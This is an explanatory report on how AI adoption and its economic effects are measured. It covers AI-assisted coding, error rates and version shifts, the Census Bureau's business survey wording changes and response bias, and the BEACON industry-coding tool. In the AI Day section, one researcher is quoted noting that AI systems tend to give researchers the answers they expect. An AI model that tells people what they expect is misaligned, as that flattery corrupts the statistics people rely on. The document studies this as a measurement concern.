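# Measuring AI adoption and AI's productivity effects with AI-assisted statistics

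## How AI came to be used in measuring AI, and how its errors enter

Governments, researchers and AI companies publish figures on what share of firms and workers use artificial intelligence (AI), which occupations have tasks it could perform, and how many hours it saves. Some of these figures come from ordinary questionnaires and arithmetic. Others rely on an AI system for steps such as sorting job descriptions into official categories, filling in missing answers, scoring occupations, or estimating how long a task would have taken a person working alone. Reflexive measurement means measuring AI's spread or effects with a procedure that uses AI.

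Such a procedure can be cheap and quite accurate but still mislead. AI systems make mistakes, and the pattern of mistakes can change when a developer replaces one model with another. A rise in the published number may then reflect a change in the economy or a change in the AI used to measure it, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. The effect of these mistakes depends largely on the step at which AI is used, so this section first describes the ordinary steps in producing a statistic.

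### How a statistic is made

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025) gives statistical offices everywhere a shared description of their work. It splits production into eight phases, and an office can skip steps or return to earlier ones.

To survey firms about whether they use AI, statisticians first need a frame, which is a list of every unit they want to describe, in this case every business with employees. They draw a sample from it and send those firms a questionnaire. Some answers are ticked boxes, but others are short descriptions of what the firm makes or what a worker does, which someone has to convert into codes from an official list, such as NAICS (the North American Industry Classification System) for industries or the SOC (the Standard Occupational Classification) for jobs. The statisticians then check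 for answers that look wrong, duplicated or missing. They may impute missing values, which means estimating them from other data.

Statisticians then weight the answers so that the sample represents the whole population. Each respondent counts for many, and the weights also compensate, as far as they can, for those who never replied. In the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 US households used to calculate the unemployment rate, one respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the rate. Statisticians add up the weighted answers, compare the totals with earlier rounds and other sources, remove anything that could identify a respondent, and publish the results.

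UNECE names coding as one step where machine learning (software that learns a rule from examples) or other AI may be used, and adds that users may need extra explanation of the resulting outputs. Weighting treats a wrong code the same as a right one, so it multiplies the error. A wrong code is also harder to notice than a missing answer, which leaves a blank. In *The Code Says 999999*, Brock Webb, the Census Bureau's AI lead, points out that a bad NAICS code in the output file looks like a valid code.

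### Why agencies are adopting AI

Fewer people answer surveys than ten years ago. The monthly US jobs report draws on one survey of households and one of employers. Between 2015 and 2025, the response rate fell from 87 to 69 percent for the household survey and from 62 to 42 percent for the employer survey, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Statistics* (2026). Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* puts the household survey's response rate at 64 percent in November 2025, the lowest in recent history.

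Falling response rates make survey estimates less precise, and bias them if the people who refuse differ from those who answer. In April 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) loosened its precision standard for the household survey, which must now be able to detect a change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate instead of 0.2. Bias is harder to judge. BLS cautions that response rates are a poor guide to it, and still calls the household estimates reliable in *CPS Response Rates*.

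Falling response rates make each completed survey answer more expensive, because interviewers have to return repeatedly, and AI does little to persuade reluctant households to respond. Meanwhile, the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) describes staff losses and funding shortfalls across the federal agencies. The agencies therefore have to save money elsewhere, and the clerical work after collection is an obvious place to look. The American Community Survey alone gathers industry and occupation details on nearly 2.5 million people a year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Using an Autocoder to Code Industry & Occupation*. Language models now spare its clerks about 500,000 cases a year. A different machine-learning tool cut manual classification in the 2022 Economic Census by 58 percent, according to U.S. Census Bureau slides.

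The text itself has also become harder to handle. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully* (Gerard, 2026) quotes Lynda Laughlin, who heads the Census Bureau's branch for industry and occupation statistics, as saying that the older coding software declined because language changed and the quality of what respondents write got worse. Large language models, which learn to predict and produce text from vast amounts of it, handle misspelt or unusual wording better than fixed rules do.

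The use of AI in official statistics predates chatbots. In the 1960s, the US National Center for Health Statistics built rule-based software to code causes of death. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 count of 136 machine-learning projects at statistical offices in 25 countries, including 78 on classification and 22 on imputation.

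Laughlin spoke at the AI Day for Federal Statistics, a half-day meeting in Washington on April 30, 2026. The National Academies' Committee on National Statistics convened it with the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology and the National Institute of Statistical Sciences. The National Academies' programme, *AI Day for Federal Statistics 2026* (2026), lists 44 posters. Several used AI in statistical work, and several others measured AI's effects on jobs, firms and productivity. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' account of the meeting, *AI Day for Federal Statistics 2026 Highlights Expanding Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes AI as "quickly becoming foundational" to the field. Savings were part of the appeal. Benjamin Rogers of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said AI had saved his agency $3.7 million in labour costs and nearly 41,460 staff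 hours.

David Matteson, the institute's director, also warned that unless statisticians are involved before an agency deploys a system, "we risk optimizing the wrong thing extremely well." Kristina Gligorić of Johns Hopkins University asked how an agency could know whether AI-generated answers carry information or only noise, and noted that such systems tend to give researchers the answers they expect. Cordell Golden of the National Center for Health Statistics worried about models retaining confidential data. Laughlin gave the warning most relevant to measurement, that an agency has to know where a model's errors concentrate and how they affect the published figures, not only how often the model is right.

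### Four roles for AI

AI can code text supplied by a person or a firm, which means assigning it to a category. For example, it might classify a person's job as dental hygienist, or an annual report as one that mentions using AI. An expert can check the result fairly well by reading the same text and coding it independently. There is a correct answer, though the expert may also get it wrong, or the text may contain too little information for anyone to code it.

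AI can estimate missing values from other data when there is no text to read, either because a respondent skipped the question or because the data source never asked it. At the AI Day, Michael Dalton of BLS presented a poster on imputing workers' occupations from payroll data to track transitions driven by AI. If the imputation model is itself an AI system, the resulting figures are reflexive, because AI is used to measure AI's effects. Researchers can check the imputed occupations only if they can find the true ones elsewhere for at least some of the workers.

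AI's third role is to rate AI's own abilities or effects. Researchers give a model a list of occupational tasks and ask which of them AI could speed up, or give it a transcript and ask how long a person would have needed. Often nobody knows the true value, so the usual test is agreement with human raters. Models can correlate equally well with human scores and still differ widely in how high they score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All twelve correlated about equally with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points in average severity. That might not matter much for ranking essays, but a claim that AI saves forty minutes per task depends on the level of the ratings, which correlation ignores. Averaging several runs of one model made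 its scores steadier in Sunkavalli's data but did not make them as accurate as those of a second trained human.

Finally, AI can generate the survey answers themselves. Researchers may use a model to simulate respondents, or a real respondent may have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. In AI's other three roles, at least part of the evidence comes from outside the model, but the only real way to check generated answers is to ask people.

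Two of these roles, text classification and synthetic respondents, already dominate the research literature. *More Parameters Than Populations* (Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on language models in survey research and found that the applied work was concentrated in those two areas and in drafting questionnaires. Drafting is not one of the four roles, because it involves the questions people are asked rather than their answers. A single statistic can also combine roles, as when one model codes occupations and another rates them.

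### How mistakes turn into a wrong total

Two numbers describe how well a system assigns yes-or-no labels. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it labels yes, and specificity is the share of false cases that it labels no. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example in which the language model GPT-5.4 marked pairs drawn from different reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or not similar. Out of 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly labeled 61 of the 70 similar ones, a sensitivity of 87.1 percent, and 91 of the 94 others, a specificity of 96.8 percent.

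Now let *p* be the true share of firms that use AI. The share that the system reports is

observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the users the system correctly identifies, and the second counts the non-users it mislabels as users. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this relation to labels from language models and traces the estimator based on it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Solving the relation for *p* is part of correcting estimates.

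AI users that the software misses lower the total, and non-users that it counts as users raise it. These errors cancel only if they are equal in number, which high accuracy does not ensure. Software that classifies most cases correctly can therefore still produce a badly biased total, a problem Meertens and colleagues call misclassification bias.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms use AI, and that this number does not change. A statistical office labels the firms with one model and later switches to a newer one. The newer model correctly labels 95 percent of AI users (its sensitivity), up from 80 percent with the older model. Both models correctly label 98 percent of non-users (their specificity).

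| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Users labelled as users | 160 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Non-users labelled as users | 16 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Measured adoption rate of firms | 17.6% | 20.6% |
| True adoption rate of firms | 20% | 20% |

The published series rises by 3 percentage points, or about a sixth, although no firm has changed what it does. The upgrade raised accuracy over all firms from 94.4 to 97.4 percent and brought the published figure closer to the truth. Both figures are defensible, but the growth between them is an artefact of the change of method. Statisticians call such a change a series break, and a reader who does not know about the switch cannot detect it.

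By the same formula, the older model's two errors cancel when true adoption is about 9 percent. The measured share is too high below that point and too low above it. The newer model's errors cancel at about 29 percent, so at a true rate of 20 percent the switch to it turned an understatement into an overstatement. False positives distort the measured share most when the thing counted is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for harmful posts online. At a true adoption rate of 2 percent, the older model would report 3.6 percent, and more than half of the firms it counted as users would not use AI. The errors also make growth look too small. With the older model, a true rise from 20 to 30 percent would appear as a rise from 17.6 to 25.4 percent.

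New model versions have shifted results this way in essay grading. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested moved the average score, one of them by 133 points out of 1,000, enough to make pupils seem to have got much worse when only the grader had changed. The direction of a shift is hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave identical research proposals to older and newer versions of three model families. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model seemed stricter, but the difference was too small to be sure. The newer Mistral model gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, so its scores barely distinguished between them. Essays and research proposals are not business surveys, so these results are a poor guide to how large a shift to expect in an adoption rate. They do make it unsafe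 to assume that the shift is zero, or that it is always upward as in the example. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that commercial cloud models may change without notice, so an office might not know that a switch has happened.

Keeping one model indefinitely solves only part of the problem. Meertens and colleagues observe that statistical offices often train a classifier once and use it for years because fresh hand-labelled data are expensive, and that the population and its language change in the meantime. The Census Bureau's old coding software became outdated in this way. The vocabulary for AI has changed faster than most. A classifier that learned to look for "machine learning" could easily miss a firm that writes only about its copilots and agents, and the classifier's sensitivity would fall while adoption grew.

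### Errors that depend on AI use

So far the error rates have been the same for every kind of firm. Suppose that 30 percent of growing firms and 10 percent of shrinking firms use AI. With the older model in the example, the measured rates would be 25.4 and 9.8 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15.6, but growing firms still have the higher rate, so an analyst would at worst underestimate the link between AI and growth.

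Differential error is labelling error whose rate depends on the outcome studied, and it can create the appearance of a link where none exists. Suppose 20 percent of both growing and shrinking firms use AI. The system works from company websites, and growing firms put more on theirs, so it finds 95 percent of the AI users among growing firms but only 80 percent among shrinking ones. It reports that 20.6 percent of growing firms and 17.6 percent of shrinking firms use AI, and the analyst concludes that AI goes with growth. If the two sensitivities were swapped, AI would appear to hold the same firms back. A single pair of error rates for the whole data set would not reveal the problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists this among its limitations, because its correction takes the rates from the 164 checked pairs and assumes that they hold across 65,704.

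Most survey error is unrelated to AI use. An example is software that confuses bakeries with bakery wholesalers, making the industry tables less accurate, if it does so equally often for AI users and non-users. Errors related to AI use can also arise when no AI is used to produce the statistics. If firms that use AI are more willing to answer questions about it, the estimated adoption rate will be too high unless the survey weights happen to correct for the difference.

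Reflexive measurement can also produce this second kind of error in other ways. A firm that drafts its answers with a chatbot may produce standard wording that a language model codes well, while the model may misclassify a non-user's hurried note. A model that is poor at some task may also be poor at judging how long a person would need for it, so the errors would be largest where the result is most in doubt. The size of these effects has to be measured and may differ between data sources.

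Timing is perhaps the most awkward of them. A new language model gives firms a reason to adopt AI, and in the same months it may replace the model that labels those firms' answers. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that true adoption rises from 20 to 22 percent in the quarter of the switch. The measured rate rises by almost 5 points, from 17.6 to 22.5 percent, although true adoption rose by only 2. The office could detect the effect of the switch by running the newer model on the earlier quarter's records, which would give a rate of 20.6 percent. To repeat the comparison on later records, the office would also need the older model, which may no longer be available. Sunkavalli lost access to one of the twelve graders halfway through the study, when its provider restricted it as a legacy version.

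## The Census Bureau's survey of business AI use

The most widely quoted figure for AI use by American businesses comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau has run every two weeks since 2022. For the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent of businesses with employees said they had used AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running copy of the Census results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau's published method uses no AI to calculate that percentage from the answers. The figure can still mislead, because the Bureau has changed the question twice and only about one business in ten replies.

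### How the survey works

Each year the Census Bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from its register. Almost any nonfarm business with employees and at least $1,000 in receipts can be chosen. The exceptions include railroads, religious organizations, investment funds and government bodies. The Bureau splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). The panels take turns receiving the survey, one every two weeks, so each business gets it every 12 weeks for a year and then stays out of the sample for at least another year. The form has 24 core questions and takes about nine minutes. Answering is voluntary, and the Bureau leaves out replies that arrive after the panel's Sunday-night deadline.

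The Bureau samples the same percentage of businesses in nearly every combination of state and sector. The headline rate counts each firm equally, regardless of size, and about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, so the rate mostly describes small firms.

The survey's response rate is low. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded between November 2025 and February 2026, a period covering all six panels, for a response rate of around 10 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist, puts the number of responses in a single round at about 20,000.

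The rate fluctuates because successive rounds go to different panels of businesses. It fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two rounds in early 2026, then rose to 18.2 percent in the next. Allen averages four rounds at a time to smooth out these changes. A six-round average is smoother still because it includes every panel once.

With simple random sampling and a true rate of 18 percent, the 90 percent margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points for one round of 20,000 replies and 0.2 for the pooled 117,000. The survey's actual margins are somewhat wider because the replies carry unequal weights, but sampling error is still a small concern compared with which businesses reply.

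### From answers to a percentage

The Bureau doesn't edit the answers. A business that ticks "yes" counts as an AI user even if the rest of its form makes that look unlikely. If a business skips the question, the Bureau leaves it out of the calculation for that question and doesn't use a model to fill in the answer. The Bureau did edit one supplement, on working from home, using only arithmetic to rescale percentages that didn't add up to 100. AI can still affect the results through errors in the register's industry codes or through a respondent who has a chatbot fill in the form.

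To make up for the businesses that don't reply, the Bureau raises the weights of those that do. It first groups each panel by state and business size (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more). If 1,000 equally weighted businesses in a group received the survey and 100 replied, the Bureau multiplies the weight of each reply by ten. It then repeats the adjustment by sector and size, starting from the new weights. Adjusting for state, sector and size in a single step would leave many groups with fewer than ten replies and make the estimates unstable.

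The size groups are coarse. The top one includes both firms with 25 employees and firms with 25,000, whose AI use differs a great deal. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds up to October 2026 and found that 23.8 percent of businesses with 20 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 40.7 percent of those with 250 or more. If the largest firms respond more readily than others in their group, the weights don't correct the imbalance. The effect on the national rate is small because fewer than 1 percent of firms have 250 or more employees.

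A difference in response rates between AI users and non-users of the same size, state and sector could matter much more. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 similar businesses use AI, a true adoption rate of 18 percent. Suppose also that 25 percent of the users reply, perhaps because the subject interests them, and 20 percent of the non-users do.

| | Use AI | Don't use AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses sampled | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
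| Replies | 45 | 164 | 209 |
| After weighting back to 1,000 | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

The published rate would be 21.5 percent, or 3.5 points too high. Weighting can't correct this because every reply in the group gets the same weight, which leaves AI users' share of the total unchanged.

The response rates in this example are about twice the survey's real ones, but only their ratio matters. If *p* is the true adoption rate and *r* is the response rate of AI users divided by that of non-users, then

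published rate = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

If 12.5 percent of AI users and 10 percent of other businesses reply, *r* is still 1.25 and the estimate is still 21.5 percent. If AI users were instead busier and replied only 80 percent as often as other businesses, the estimate would be 14.9 percent rather than the true 18 percent. A larger sample would not fix either error.

Nobody outside the Bureau can say which case is closer to the truth, and the Bureau may not know either. It states in its methodology that it does not directly measure errors of this kind. A steady bias would have a limited effect on the measured trend. With *r* fixed at 1.25, a true rise from 18 to 25 percent would appear as a rise from 21.5 to 29.4 percent. A change in who replies could distort the trend more. If *r* drifted from 1 to 1.25 while adoption did not change, the published rate would climb by 3.5 points, almost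 half of its increase between November 2025 and October 2026.

### Three versions of one question

From September 2023, the Bureau asked each business whether it had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau replaced the quoted words with "in any of its business functions". It kept the two-week period and the examples of AI, which included machine learning and voice recognition.

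| When the Bureau collected answers | What it asked about | Adoption rate of firms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to early October 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| October 6 to November 16, 2025 | No survey | No data |
| November 17, 2025 to October 18, 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From October 19, 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

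The 2025 gap exists because the federal government shutdown cancelled three rounds of the survey, which the Bureau will not collect retrospectively. The Bureau introduced the new wording as soon as work resumed, so the two wordings were never used at the same time, and its methodology gives no factor for linking the old series to the new one.

The measured adoption rate jumped by about 7 points in the eight weeks between the last round with the old question and the first with the new one. The change of wording probably accounts for more than 5 of those points. Under the old question, adoption rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, a pace that would add about 0.6 points in eight weeks. Under the new question, it rose by 7.3 points in 46 weeks, a pace that would add about 1.3.

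Dividing the new figures by a fixed number won't make them comparable with the old ones, because the new question's effect varied by industry. Allen found that it raised measured adoption by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. It also changed the pattern by firm size. The smallest and largest firms were among the heaviest users under the old wording, but the smallest firms' lead over other small firms disappeared under the new one.

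According to the survey's calendar, the sample that began in July 2025 received the old question before the shutdown and the new one after it, so some businesses will have answered both. In principle, the Bureau could use its own records to link their replies and count how many went from "no" to "yes". That count still wouldn't separate businesses that had just started using AI from those that had already been using it in, say, marketing.

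The old wording had already misled people. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* took the last results under it as a sign that business demand for AI was flimsy, citing a sharp fall in AI use at companies with more than 250 employees. By then the Bureau had ended that series and was collecting answers to the broader question, and by October 2026 about 41 percent of those large companies were answering yes. The earlier fall may have been real or just noise.

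Researchers had also wondered why so many American workers used AI at firms that apparently did not. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and his co-authors attribute most of this gap to the survey question, which asked about AI use in production. In the European Union's survey, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Roughly 7 percent of US firms reported production use in early 2025. If they followed the European pattern, 34 percent of US firms would have been using AI for some purpose.

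The reworded US question yielded only half that. Bick and his co-authors suggest that fewer firms say yes to a single general question than to the European form, which lists eight technologies. Some respondents also seem to have read "producing goods or services" in the old question broadly, as a law firm or an advertising agency reasonably might. If so, multiplying the old figure by five was bound to give too high an estimate. In the supplement that the Bureau attached to the survey that winter, production was among the least common uses of AI. It must have ranked below information technology, which 41 percent of AI-using firms named, so fewer than 7.4 percent of all firms used AI in production. Yet about 10 percent had just said yes to the old question.

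The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It now asks businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The examples also changed, and now include customer-service agents and generative tools for marketing, design and coding.

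IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent in the first round with the new term. "No" fell from 65.8 to 61.9 percent, and "yes" fell from 24.6 to 24.2. The Bureau counts "do not know" as an answer, so more confusion lowers the adoption rate. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. Confusion over the name is the obvious explanation, but the Bureau hasn't offered one, and one round isn't enough to separate the effect of the name from that of the new examples or ordinary variation between panels.

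### What AI-using firms do with it

The supplement ran from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026. Its main result was that 18 percent of firms had used AI in at least one business function, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent had used AI, or 60 to 70 percent weighted by employment.

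Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 functions on the survey form. The most common was sales and marketing, at 52 percent of AI-using firms, followed by strategy and business development at 45 percent.

The Bureau also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and 23 percent of firms said yes, or 41 percent weighted by employment. These rates are higher than the 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent weighted by employment, that reported using AI in a business function. In at least 5 percent of firms, therefore, workers used AI although the firm reported no use in any business function. Other firms reported the reverse. Where workers used generative AI, the most common tasks were writing or editing (85 percent), searching for information (50 percent) and analysing documents (47 percent).

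Two-thirds of firms using AI said that it helped with tasks but replaced none. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced a small number.

Few firms reported any effect on jobs. The Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent said AI had increased employment and 2.6 percent said it had decreased employment. Two years later the shares were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, and 95.7 percent reported no change.

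The 2 percent figure is easy to overinterpret, partly because sources differ on its base. Bonney and colleagues write of 2 percent of firms, while *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin 2026), a talk by a senior Census Bureau official, describes the earlier round's answers as those of AI adopters. About 0.4 percent of all firms had cut jobs because of AI if the base is adopters, and roughly one adopter in nine had done so if the base is all firms. The figure also counts firms rather than jobs, so a company that cuts 5,000 jobs counts the same as a shop that cuts one. It also depends on respondents' own views of what would have happened without AI.

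Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report cuts if they used AI in more functions or had spent more on changing how they operate. After accounting for those two factors, workers' use of AI in their own tasks was not significantly associated with cuts. This is consistent with people losing jobs when a company reorganizes around AI, rather than when its staff start drafting emails with it. But firms that were going to restructure anyway may also buy the most AI. The same problem affects the finding that broader AI use goes with better business performance, and Jarmin warns that causal effects are hard to estimate from this survey or any other.

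### Why other surveys report 41 or 78 percent

Allen compared the BTOS with two other surveys from late 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey polls 5,000 to 6,000 individuals about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty polls business executives, 1,032 of whom answered its AI questions.

| Survey, late 2025 | What the percentage describes | Result |
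|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| BTOS supplement, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm used AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Executive survey, language models only | Workers whose firm uses them | 54% |
| Executive survey, any AI | Workers whose firm uses it | 78% |

Allen thinks the biggest reason the surveys' results differ is what each survey counts and whom it samples. Firms with fewer than 50 employees, which use AI less than larger firms, supply 90 percent of replies to the BTOS but only 38 percent of replies to the executive survey. Businesses with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

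This explains some of the gap between 18 and 78 percent, but probably less than Allen suggests. Weighting the Census answers by employment, as the executive survey does, raises the rate only to 32 percent. Even the largest firms in the sectors that use AI most reached no more than 70 percent, so no reweighting of the Census answers could produce 78 percent. Weights don't change the executive survey's result much either, since its unweighted rate was 69 percent. Most of the gap must come from differences in the questions, the people who answer them, or the firms that choose to take part.

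The surveys' questions differ. The executives saw a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as language models. A manager who wouldn't think of a warehouse robot as "AI" might tick a box marked "robotics". The BTOS originally asked a question meant to capture only substantial use, and Allen suspects that some respondents still read it that way.

Executives may also know more than BTOS respondents about whether their business uses AI. In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of BTOS respondents said they didn't know. Counting all of them as users would still leave the rate below 30 percent, so these answers can't explain the whole gap, though some respondents who answered "no" may have been wrong. Executives may also feel some pressure to report AI use, now that investors ask about it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of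 nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, including the American executives. More than two-thirds said they regularly used AI themselves, but their average use was 1.5 hours a week. Much of the gap between the surveys may come from light use like this, which some respondents count and others don't.

The figure for workers has a similar range, depending on how recent or frequent the use is. About 41 percent said they used generative AI for their job, 35 percent had done so in the previous week, and 12 percent every day.

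The household survey's estimate that 41 percent of workers use AI is also hard to reconcile with what firms report. In the BTOS supplement, firms where at least some workers used AI in their tasks accounted for 41 percent of employment. Not everyone at those firms will use AI, so the share of workers who do should be well below that. Part of the discrepancy could come from government workers, whom the business survey doesn't cover. The rest suggests that firms don't know about some of their workers' AI use, or that people who take surveys about AI use it more than most. Allen doubts that hidden use by workers is still a major cause of the differences, because executives themselves report such high rates. But the people filling in the Census form may be less well informed than those executives.

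An unusual sample can produce an even higher number. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, and 86 percent used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Census survey's rate for businesses with fewer than 50 employees was 21 to 24 percent at about that time. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably not typical, and the report limits its findings to the businesses surveyed.

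The BTOS remains the best source for the share of American firms that use AI, as Allen concludes. It does not reliably show how many people work with AI. Its 18 percent and another survey's 78 percent measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence of rapid growth.

The choice of measure can also change research findings. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found that output grew faster after 2020 in industries within states where more workers reported using AI. They did not find this pattern when they used BTOS rates by industry, which don't vary by state in their analysis.

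### Do businesses know what they will do next?

The Bureau also asks each business whether it expects to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with actual use six months later. Businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate.

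In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent in six months. It grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 percent were using it.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) paper *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error within 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries. An error of 2 points is modest when a fifth of firms use AI, but in late 2023, when about 4 percent did, it would have been half the total. The rewording of the survey question also makes it harder to compare predictions with actual use. A business that answered in the summer of 2025 was predicting its use of AI in production, but six months later the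 Census Bureau asked about its use in any function. Comparing predictions from late 2025 with use in the spring of 2026 avoids this problem, because both questions had the broader wording by then. But this is only one good forecast, and BEA wants a longer series before concluding that businesses have learned to predict better.

A close match between expected and actual use also doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. If businesses that use AI are more likely to respond to the survey, both estimates will be too high, possibly by several points, even if they match closely.

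Highfill and Samuels also checked whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI. They took the reasons for using AI that businesses gave in a 2019 survey, such as automating tasks, and looked for matching changes in their industries' output, inputs and productivity. They found some, including heavier use of research and development, but often there was no clear link. Industry averages can miss such effects, since a few early adopters could have met their goals without changing the average much.

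*Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* describes a 2026 proposal to repeat the AI supplement with minor changes, move AI questions into the core questionnaire, and add a question about how uncertain businesses are. A third supplement would be valuable, especially for the employment question, if the Bureau keeps that question's wording the same.

When the Census Bureau wants to change a question's wording, it could still send the old version to a random half of a panel for a round or two. Each half would return about 10,000 replies, enough to measure the effect of the wording to within about a percentage point. Had the Bureau done this in November 2025, it could have measured how much of the 7-point jump came from the new wording.

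## Machine coding of industries and occupations

The Census Bureau can turn BTOS answers into a percentage without AI, but it needs each business's industry code to draw the sample, weight the replies and publish separate adoption rates for sectors such as construction and finance. Some of those codes very likely began as suggestions from a machine-learning tool called BEACON. Statistics on people's jobs rely much more heavily on machine coding. In late 2025 the Bureau began using a large language model to code occupations reported in the American Community Survey, while economists were searching occupation data for signs of AI's effects.

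### How BEACON suggests industry codes

Every five years, the Economic Census collects revenue, payroll and employment figures for around 8 million business establishments, which are single locations such as a shop or a factory. Each establishment needs one of about 1,000 NAICS industry codes. The form offers a short list of likely activities. In 2017, a business that found nothing suitable on the list could type its own description in a box, and a clerk often had to work out the code. For 2022, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 Economic Census Methodology*, the Bureau connected that box to a machine-learning tool called BEACON (Business Establishment Automated Classification of NAICS). BEACON returns a ranked list of codes while the respondent is still filling in the form, and the respondent chooses from it.

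BEACON is much simpler than a chatbot. It drops common words, corrects misspellings and merges variants, so that "mfg" and "manufacturing" count as one term (Whitehead and Dumbacher 2023, *Ensemble Modeling Techniques for NAICS Classification in the Economic Census*). It then looks up which codes went with each term in its training data. "Tutor" points strongly to exam preparation and tutoring, while "store" appears under so many codes that it barely narrows the choice.

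BEACON uses three models for this lookup. Given "car repair", one uses the two words both separately and together, another uses only the pair, and the third uses only past descriptions made up of exactly those terms. BEACON averages their results into a score from 0 to 100 for each code. Whitehead and Dumbacher found that an extra layer of models improved the single best guess but not the list of candidates, and a respondent only needs a good list.

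BEACON's training data contain over 3.7 million coded descriptions, according to *Industry Self-Classification in the Economic Census* (2024). About 1.6 million are past answers to the Economic Census. Another 1.5 million, including duplicates, come from a Census Bureau classification system, and about 865,000 come from forms that new businesses file with the tax authorities. The business owners' own descriptions are the most similar to the text BEACON will have to classify, but some of them have the wrong code.

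Wiley (2026), in *2022: A Machine Learning Odyssey*, reports that the number of descriptions left for clerks fell from 400,000 to 168,000, the 58 percent cut mentioned earlier. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau NAICS Implementation Action Plan for OMB* (2024) instead gives a fall from 500,000 to 166,000, or about two-thirds. Neither figure measures accuracy, since a description that never reaches a clerk may have the wrong code.

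The Bureau measured accuracy in a field test in the winter of 2021–22. It sent the new form to 37,000 single-location businesses. It already had codes it trusted for a third of them, and about 7,000 of that third replied. BEACON's list included the correct six-digit code 90.1 percent of the time, and respondents picked it in 83.7 percent of those cases, for an overall success rate of 75.5 percent.

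Of every 100 businesses, then, about 10 never saw the right code and about 15 saw it but chose another. People made more of the mistakes than the software did, so a more powerful model could correct only some of them. Business owners have told the Bureau's interviewers that NAICS feels artificial and doesn't match the way they keep their records.

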